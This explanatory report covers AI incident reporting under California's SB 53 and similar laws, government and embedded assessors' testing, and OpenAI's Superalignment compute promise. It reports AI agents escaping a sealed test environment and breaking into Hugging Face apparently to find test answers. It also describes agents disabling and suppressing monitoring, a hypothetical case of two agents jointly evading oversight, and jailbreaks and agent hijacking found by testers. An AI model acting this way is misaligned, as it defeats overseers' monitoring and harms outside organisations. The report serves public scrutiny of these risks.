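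If they answer yes, Alder has until 17 March to report the incident, assuming the 15 days start when the engineer notices it. (*How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm article on Mondaq, lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined.) The report has to include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved in-house use. Alder could meet this requirement without explaining how the two agents came to cooperate.

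Cal OES must review the report and can pass it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The law exempts incident reports from California's public-records act, so a journalist who requests a copy won't get one. Even legislators may see a version without the details that Alder calls trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

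In June, Alder releases the model. Its model report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't require a list of incidents. Alder couldn't claim that its agents had never evaded its monitoring, since that would be a false statement about how it manages risk, but it could leave the subject out.

From 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with combined figures and no names. Alder's incident might appear there as one of three under "deception." The public is unlikely to learn more unless Alder discloses it, someone leaks it, or the attorney general sues. An Alder employee could report a danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, but that report would also be confidential, and SB 53's own protection from retaliation covers only staff whose job includes managing these risks.

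### What the first year made public

Cal OES didn't have its official reporting system ready when the law took effect, and in early 2026 its website only gave contact details for sending reports. Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a secure portal, which members of the public can also use. The page doesn't show how many reports have arrived, and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't tell whether the office received any incident reports in 2026.

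The law's publication requirements have given the public more to read, including separate compliance frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies must also publish risk results by the day they release a model, which would have ruled out the three-week delays of 2025.

In February 2026, the Midas Project made the first public accusation of a breach, arguing that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex violated SB 53 and the company's own framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". Any court case would center on the disagreement about what the framework's wording meant, and only the attorney general can bring one.

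### Eighty incidents, 27 of them public

Much of what the public learned about AI incidents in 2026 came from outside the law's reporting system. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents running on them escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

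The state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the break-in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Yet it probably wasn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. No injuries were reported, and Hugging Face said the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets. The fourth definition might apply if the agents deceived OpenAI in the process, but they seem to have broken in mainly to find answers to the test.

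Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes an even higher threshold for reporting, saying that companies must report only deaths, injuries and catastrophes. This omits the fourth definition but is accurate for most break-ins. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the governor asked in September for proposals to add incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, which suggests his office doubted the law covered them.

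On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, claiming that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so the case could still involve SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Unless the court counts thousands of violations, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more to the company than the fine.

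The complaint also contains a rare measurement of the reporting gap. It says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80:

27 ÷ 80 ≈ 34%

If so, the public knew of about a third of them at most. No court has tested the figures, and the 80 are cases that OpenAI reported from its testing, not 80 successful attacks. Some may have been trivial. But *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also said the company had failed to give detailed information on dozens of incidents, so outsiders can't judge how many of them mattered.

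OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with such behaviour, and that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* has the full statement). The second point is fair, because Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also escaped from tests and got into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. An attorney general's investigation makes its target look worse than rivals that nobody has questioned.

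Some of the voluntary disclosures went well beyond what the law makes public. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used in-house had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This resembles the invented case at Alder. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to keep this confidential, and the public doesn't know whether OpenAI also reported it to Cal OES.

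But companies decide when to make voluntary disclosures. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents, published in September, commit the company to leaning towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". If the complaint is right, more than 50 incidents were still unpublished two months later.

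### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI has asked California to expand SB 53 so that it requires developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description quite well.

In November a panel of four experts helped the state draw up broader recommendations. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they include expanding the incidents companies must report, cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, and protecting contractors and former employees who report dangers. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026)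 adds that the state would set baseline standards, instead of leaving companies to write their own, and could order a shutdown in an emergency. Most of these recommendations would take effect only if the Legislature passed them into law.

A 48-hour deadline would help officials warn the next target, though a company may not understand an incident after two days. Hugging Face needed longer to establish what had happened. SB 53 already lets companies file a corrected report later, so this isn't a strong objection. A wider definition would create a bigger practical problem. If one company can count 80 incidents in its own testing, Cal OES could receive hundreds of reports a year and would need staff who can tell which ones matter.

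*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also concludes that the state needs fuller information on serious incidents. (One of its writers now works for Cal OES, and another is Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.) The report says SB 53 is meant to trust companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. So far the checking is limited. Cal OES has to review incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to audit a framework or look for incidents that a company left out. California passed two more laws in 2026 to set standards for AI auditors and register them (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

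Sending more reports to the state would not by itself tell the public any more, since the records exemption would still apply.

### Laws in the EU, New York and Illinois

Three other sets of rules divide the information in a similar way.

| Rules | What is public | What goes to officials | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Incident reports; summaries of risk from in-house use | 15 days | Cal OES reviews incident reports; no required audit |
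| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where these help to deal with the risks | Full frameworks and model reports; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office; outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Incident reports | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator; no required audit |
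| Illinois's SB 315, mostly from January 2028 | Frameworks, model reports and redacted summaries of audits | Full audit reports; incident reports | 72 hours | An independent auditor, every year |

Companies can sign the voluntary EU code to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Officials get much more information under the code than under California's law, including the full report on each model. The public can get less, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

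The code also requires companies that sign it, as OpenAI did, to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days. SB 53 mostly leaves out this kind of incident. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a serious breach under the code. The AI Office doesn't have to tell the public whether it received a report.

There is no official list of the companies California's law covers, so outsiders have to guess which developers have passed 10²⁶ calculations. New York's law may solve this problem. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register with the state. New York's 72-hour deadline will also make California's 15-day deadline matter less, because a company that sells its models in both states will have to write its report within three days if the incident counts under both laws.

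According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers' safety practices. The full audit reports go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and the public will see only what remains after redaction. An auditor could find an incident that a company had wrongly decided not to report, which a regulator that relies on company reports cannot do. But the audits cover whether a company follows its own framework, so they can't make a weak framework stronger.

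### Incident databases and private sharing

Without official reports, outsiders rely on public databases. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents that people submit, usually with a link to news coverage. The OECD's incident monitor scans the news automatically. Both are useful for harms that people outside the company can see, such as a wrongful arrest or a faked video of a politician.

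Neither database would contain the incident at Alder, because no journalist could write about it. The databases also reflect what journalists find interesting, so a rise in entries might mean that AI is causing more harm, or that newspapers have assigned more reporters to cover it. The databases are a poor source on failures inside AI companies, including most failures that involve several agents working together on a company's own code.

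Developers also have a private channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, such as ways around safeguards; threats, such as attempts to manipulate a model; and abilities that could cause serious harm.

This can work faster than any regulator. A developer that finds a new way around its safeguards can warn its rivals before attackers try it on them, and can include technical details that would be dangerous to publish. But members decide what to share, and outsiders can't see how much they share. The arrangement also does little for a company outside the forum whose servers an escaped agent might attack. If Alder told the forum about its two agents, other developers might check their own monitoring systems, but a university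 group studying the same problem wouldn't know about the incident.

### Should incident reports be public?

The last section of SB 53 justifies secrecy on the grounds that incident reports may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is convincing until a weakness is fixed. If Alder's report explained exactly how its agents disabled the monitoring, publishing it right away could help someone do the same elsewhere. Once Alder and others have fixed the weakness, the argument is much less convincing, but the exemption has no time limit. California could adopt something similar to the practice of security researchers, who often give a software maker a few months to repair a flaw and then publish the details.

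Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding a whole report. A description of what went wrong rarely has to reveal how a company trained its model, and the state could remove any parts that do. Companies may still go to court. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a federal lawsuit against a different California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and forcing it to speak. A law that made companies publish their incident reports would probably also be challenged as forced speech.

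The best argument for confidentiality is that a company will describe its mistakes more fully if the description won't appear in the newspapers or in a customer's lawsuit. American pilots and other aviation staff report mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and doing so often protects them from penalties too. SB 53 offers less protection, because Cal OES can pass an incident report to other state agencies, and the attorney general can sue.

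Candour also matters less when reporting is compulsory, because a company that hides a clear critical safety incident risks a fine. The difficult cases are borderline ones like Alder's, where the company is the first to decide whether the law applies, and fear of publicity could well lead it to decide that the law doesn't. OpenAI's case supports both sides. The company allegedly told investigators about three times as many incidents as it told the public, so officials can learn things that companies won't publish. But the attorney general then put the number in a public lawsuit, which may make other companies more guarded when he questions them.

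The first argument for publishing incident details is that other people can use them. Hugging Face's reconstruction identified two flaws in the software that processed its datasets, and any company with a similar system could look for the same ones. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on openness, so his view is to be expected, but the company also published details of its own incident despite some damage to its reputation.

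Published details also let experts dispute a company's account. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to descriptions of the Hugging Face agents as "rogue". She argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward for a task the developer had set. The remedy depends on whether she is right. An official at Cal OES with only a company's short description would find it hard to tell which explanation is right.

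The yearly summary is a poor compromise because it withholds too much. NASA publishes individual accounts from its aviation system with the names removed, so that other pilots can read what happened and why. Cal OES will publish combined figures at best. Its job is harder than NASA's because there are thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so a detailed account might reveal which company wrote it. Publishing each account a year late, after removing technical details that are still dangerous, would reduce that risk but not eliminate it. Without names, people also couldn't use the accounts to compare companies.

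### What emissions reporting suggests

Some evidence from a different field suggests that public reporting changes what companies do. In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and colleagues compared those companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe before and after the rule, and found the 8% cut in emissions that Saeri and colleagues cite. The British companies' gross profit margins did not change significantly.

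The researchers used independently verified emissions data from the EU's carbon market. Figures for each industrial site were already public before 2013, but the new requirement made each company put a total in a document that its investors read. This is encouraging for anyone who wants AI companies to report in a common format, because it suggests that making information easy to find and compare can matter even when a determined researcher could already have found it.

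The comparison supports SB 53's public disclosures much better than its confidential reports. British companies had to publish their emissions under their own names, so investors, customers and campaigners could see which ones were doing badly. When a company's incidents appear only in an anonymous summary, nobody outside the government can tell which company to pressure. Officials could still pressure it privately, but the emissions study doesn't show how well that works.

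Incidents are also harder to count than emissions. A power station's emissions can be calculated from the fuel it burns, but a developer finds an agent's deception only if it looks. If California published the number of incidents by company, the developer with the best monitoring might report the most incidents, and the easiest way to lower the number would be to monitor less. Developers could instead report incidents together with how many hours their agents ran and what share of that activity they checked. OpenAI's 80 incidents would be alarming in a thousand test runs, but much less so in ten million.

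## What governments and outside assessors publish

California's law is one of more than a thousand laws, bills, standards and policies that public bodies have written about AI. Together these documents show which risks officials have noticed. Governments also test AI models, and private assessors have recently begun to work inside two of the leading developers. Both see things the public doesn't, so how much the public learns from their work depends on what they are free to publish.

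### The risks that government documents address

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University keeps an archive of AI governance documents called AGORA. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) tried an automated method on more than 950 of them to find out which of the 24 risks in the MIT taxonomy they cover, and reported the work in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. They had five language models and six human reviewers classify six documents and compared the results. According to CSET, they then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the whole archive.

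Six documents is a small test sample, especially for rare risks. Fewer than 2% of US federal documents mention multi-agent risks, so the six may not have included any example. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic check of the model's output is still under way.

An update to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), announced in April, covers more than 1,000 documents. The most covered risks are now security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. AI welfare, multi-agent risks and the devaluation of human effort are the least covered, as they were in the pilot.

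Governance failure, meaning that rules and institutions can't keep up with AI, was first on the pilot's list. Its score is probably too high in both versions, because the model tends to count phrases like "risk management" as mentions of this risk.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classifications to study 684 US federal documents. It distinguishes documents that only mention a risk from those with "good coverage", which describe specific measures against it.

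| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security vulnerabilities | 332 | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 | 40% |
| Capability and robustness | 261 | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 26% |
| Transparency and interpretability | 163 | 72 | 44% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 37 | 43% |
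| AI misalignment | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 | – |

Some of these results are almost the reverse of what companies report. None of the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, but 37% of the federal documents mention them. Some of those mentions may be calls for the United States to stay ahead of China rather than concerns about a race. A quarter of the companies acknowledged the devaluation of human creativity, mostly because of intellectual property, compared with 2% of the documents. Multi-agent risks get little attention in either group.

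### Why a mention is not a rule

A document can mention a risk in a sentence or two without requiring anyone to act on it. Hung and colleagues describe documents that require an agency to draw up a roadmap for dealing with security weaknesses but give no criteria for judging it, so an agency could comply with a very poor roadmap. No risk received good coverage in even half of the documents that mentioned it.

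Good coverage doesn't guarantee legal force either, because the 684 documents include bills that never passed. Of the documents in the wider archive that were written as binding law, only 44% were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were still proposals, according to a summary of the April update by learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*.

The counts can also make regulation look weaker than it is. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud, and only 20% of the federal documents that cover fraud mention the sector. But fraud was illegal long before AI, and banks must follow many general rules that AGORA leaves out because they weren't written for AI. Hung and colleagues therefore treat a low count as a reason to look more closely at a sector, not as proof that it is unregulated.

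Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to measure regulation more directly by scoring 21 laws and other instruments on 29 kinds of risk. An instrument got 1 point for referring to a risk, 2 for including some provisions to reduce it, and 3 if it also had a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64. The scores are one person's judgements, and the method gives narrow laws low scores. A law that dealt perfectly with one risk and ignored the other 28 would average only 0.10 (3 ÷ 29). Still, Franklin's finding that enforcement is very rare fits the federal results.

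### What government testers publish

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test models from the leading developers, mostly under voluntary agreements. The published results have varied widely in form.

| Date | Who published the results | Models | Main subjects of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | UK institute | Five, identified only by colours | Hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous tasks, safeguards |
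| November and December 2024 | Both institutes, jointly | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 | Hacking, biology, software and AI development |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent and other OpenAI products | Security flaws, safeguards against biological misuse |
| September 2025 | CAISI | Three DeepSeek models | Ability, security, censorship |
| December 2025 | UK institute | More than 30, unnamed | Trends in abilities and safeguards |

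Reports that name the model are the most useful to outsiders. In 2024, American government testers reported that publicly known tricks had defeated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. A business could consider that when choosing a model, and Anthropic's rivals could try the same tricks on their own models.

Anonymous results are better for showing how the whole field is changing. In its December 2025 report, the UK institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get round the second's. This is encouraging, but readers couldn't tell which developer had improved or whether the others had. Readers also had to rely on developers to learn whose models the institute had tested.

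Sometimes the developer publishes what a government assessor found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Under some conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

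That is an unusually frank account of a weakness, but OpenAI chose to publish it, in a post about how well the partnership was working. Outsiders can't know whether CAISI found anything that OpenAI left out. Google disclosed even less in 2025, when its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned outside testers without naming them.

CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without an agreement with the company because anyone can download them. When its testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Other researchers can download the same DeepSeek models and check these results, which is useful because an American agency may want to find that Chinese models do worse.

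### Private assessors before 2026

Private assessors have usually tested a model briefly before its release and left the developer to describe the results in its model report. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early and near-final versions of o3. It also said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide which findings to report.

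Assessors can get round this by publishing their own accounts. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the models the group has tested for developers' model reports, along with its main findings. (Scheming is when a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend.) The list includes a case in which Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Without that detail, a reader might take Apollo's involvement as a sign of approval.

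Other assessors review a developer's reasoning instead of running their own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR also considered evidence from an earlier review. It had seen five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to point out where its conclusions depend on evidence that the public can't see.

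METR also ran a joint pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR wrote private reports first, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR states in the published report that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, which tells readers much more than redactions alone would.

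### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor works inside a company for weeks or months, with access to some of its internal systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let such assessors in, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give them "employee-level" access.

Agreeing on terms was harder. Reuters reported that both companies worried assessors might take secrets to a rival. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the assessors work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

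Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November. The terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Task | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
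| SecureBio at Anthropic | The section on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Limited to that task | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
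| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | Versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only in-house |
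| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring training and fixing unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The METR agreement gives the public the strongest guarantee, because Anthropic has no veto over METR's findings. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Only assessors at the lowest level need permission to publish. METR has the highest level of access, though it can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

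OpenAI is more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that assessors publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The company also has a near-veto over certain facts. For example, if an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a model had switched off a monitoring tool, Apollo couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found the evidence itself. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

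Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in the most detail. OpenAI approves individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing power. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI turned down.

The ban on publishing results about in-house models is the most damaging of these conditions. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an unreleased model, the public report couldn't include that result. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. But outsiders can learn less from other sources about a company's in-house models than about its released ones.

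Critics thought OpenAI had failed to keep Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

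In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Illinois will require independent auditors to do this from 2028. Zvi also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, who argue that the rules make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also know how its dealings with assessors worked. One of them, Mikita Balesni, describes seeing outside assessors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had made his promise.

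Anthropic says assessors shouldn't be financially dependent on the company they assess, yet it is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said shared funding or government money would be better. A shared fund would also make it harder for a developer to punish a critical assessor by hiring someone else next time.

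### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Developers can also assess each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. They switched off some safeguards external to the models that would have interfered with the tests, so the results apply to the models rather than the products people use.

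PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarises the findings:

- Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned at least as well as its own models overall.
- It found more worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially in how they responded to people who wanted to misuse them.
- OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, and generally knew when they were uncertain.
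- The Claude models were less good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Their results on scheming were either very good or very bad, depending on the test.

The GPT-4.1 result is particularly valuable because OpenAI had published no safety report on that model. The public learned from a competitor, more than four months after the model's release, that it was easier to misuse than the more capable o3.

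Rivals who test a company's model bring different ideas and incentives. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's argument that there are too many ways to design these tests for one team to explore them all. A competitor also has the expertise to interpret strange results and little reason to make the model look good.

The two companies tested each other's models at the same time, which may have given each a reason to be polite. Each company also needed the other's cooperation, and neither had to hand over an unreleased model. GPT-5 came out too late to be included. Both companies said their newest models had improved on the ones tested, but readers had only each company's word for this.

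### How much of the reporting gap this closes

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Even if that works, the public will see much less than the evaluators do. Readers will get METR's conclusions and some of its evidence, much as shareholders get an auditor's opinion without seeing every invoice. That can be enough if readers have good reason to trust the assessor's judgement and independence.

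Even with access, outside assessors may not fully understand what they examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days there at first and six in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

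One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. He also said that people lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together. So even if a company gives an outside assessor all its records, neither of them may be able to explain what a group of agents did.

More time on site would help assessors. METR says that in another exercise, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Only a few groups have the skills for this work, and METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule against working at two companies at once would protect trade secrets but make the shortage of qualified assessors worse. It would also keep any one team from noticing that both companies had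 overlooked the same risk.

The companies that let assessors in are mostly the ones outsiders already know the most about. The four developers in METR's pilot got the four highest overall grades in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, though Meta was a distant fourth. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluations, so embedded assessors may spread further, but the agreement covers only developers that have signed it.

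When DeepSeek released version 3.2 of its model in December 2025, its model report did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run such tests and kept the results to itself, and that outsiders had no way to know. Because the weights are public, a government institute could test how the model behaves without asking DeepSeek, but it would still have to ask what the company had checked before release.

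## Money, staff and computing power spent on safety

Outside assessors mostly report on models and safeguards, and rarely on how many people work on safety at a company or how much money and computing power those people get. In 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise of computing power for safety, but even the team it was meant for couldn't tell how much to expect.

### What OpenAI promised

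On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at this research as a person and then run it on a very large scale, which would take a lot of computing power, or "compute".

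OpenAI worded its promise of computing power in two ways in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the introduction, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and in the main text it wrote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Taken literally, "to date" means a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of how much it bought later. Many readers expected more. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote in its newsletter that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post reported that the 20% applied to the compute OpenAI had secured "over the next four years".

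The difference is large because OpenAI was growing so fast. According to the research group Epoch AI, its data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year of the promise, 300 in the second and 900 in the third. The team's share would then depend on how OpenAI read its own sentence:

| Reading | First year | Second year | Third year |
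|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has, as it grows | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% or 2% of the 2023 amount for three years, and most of the rest in the fourth | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

A person familiar with the team's work gave Fortune the last three interpretations and said OpenAI never explained which one it meant. It was also unclear who would get the computing power. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done outside Superalignment.

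### What the team received

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, cites six people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team. All six said the team never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between, but the sources said senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests.

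Leike supported part of this account when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had faced the problem from the start.

*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a magazine investigation, puts the team's actual share of computing power at 1% to 2%, often on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This figure is second-hand, but it fits what Kahn's sources said.

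OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work. They favoured testing the models OpenAI was developing over theoretical work on controlling much more powerful ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes do not mention the 20%.

After Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI described this as folding them into its wider research. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI by August, including its co-founder John Schulman. In October, OpenAI also dissolved its AGI readiness team, which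 had worked on preparing for AI that matches human abilities.

OpenAI could still argue that it hasn't broken its promise, because the four years end in July 2027 and the wording doesn't rule out providing nearly all the computing power in the final year. That would be a strange plan, since in the first year OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to receive it, but an outsider can't prove that the company meant something else.

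### Why outsiders couldn't check

To check the promise, an outsider would have needed to know:

1. how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and whether chips on order counted
2. which teams and projects counted towards the 20%
3. how much OpenAI had to provide each year
4. how much those teams used

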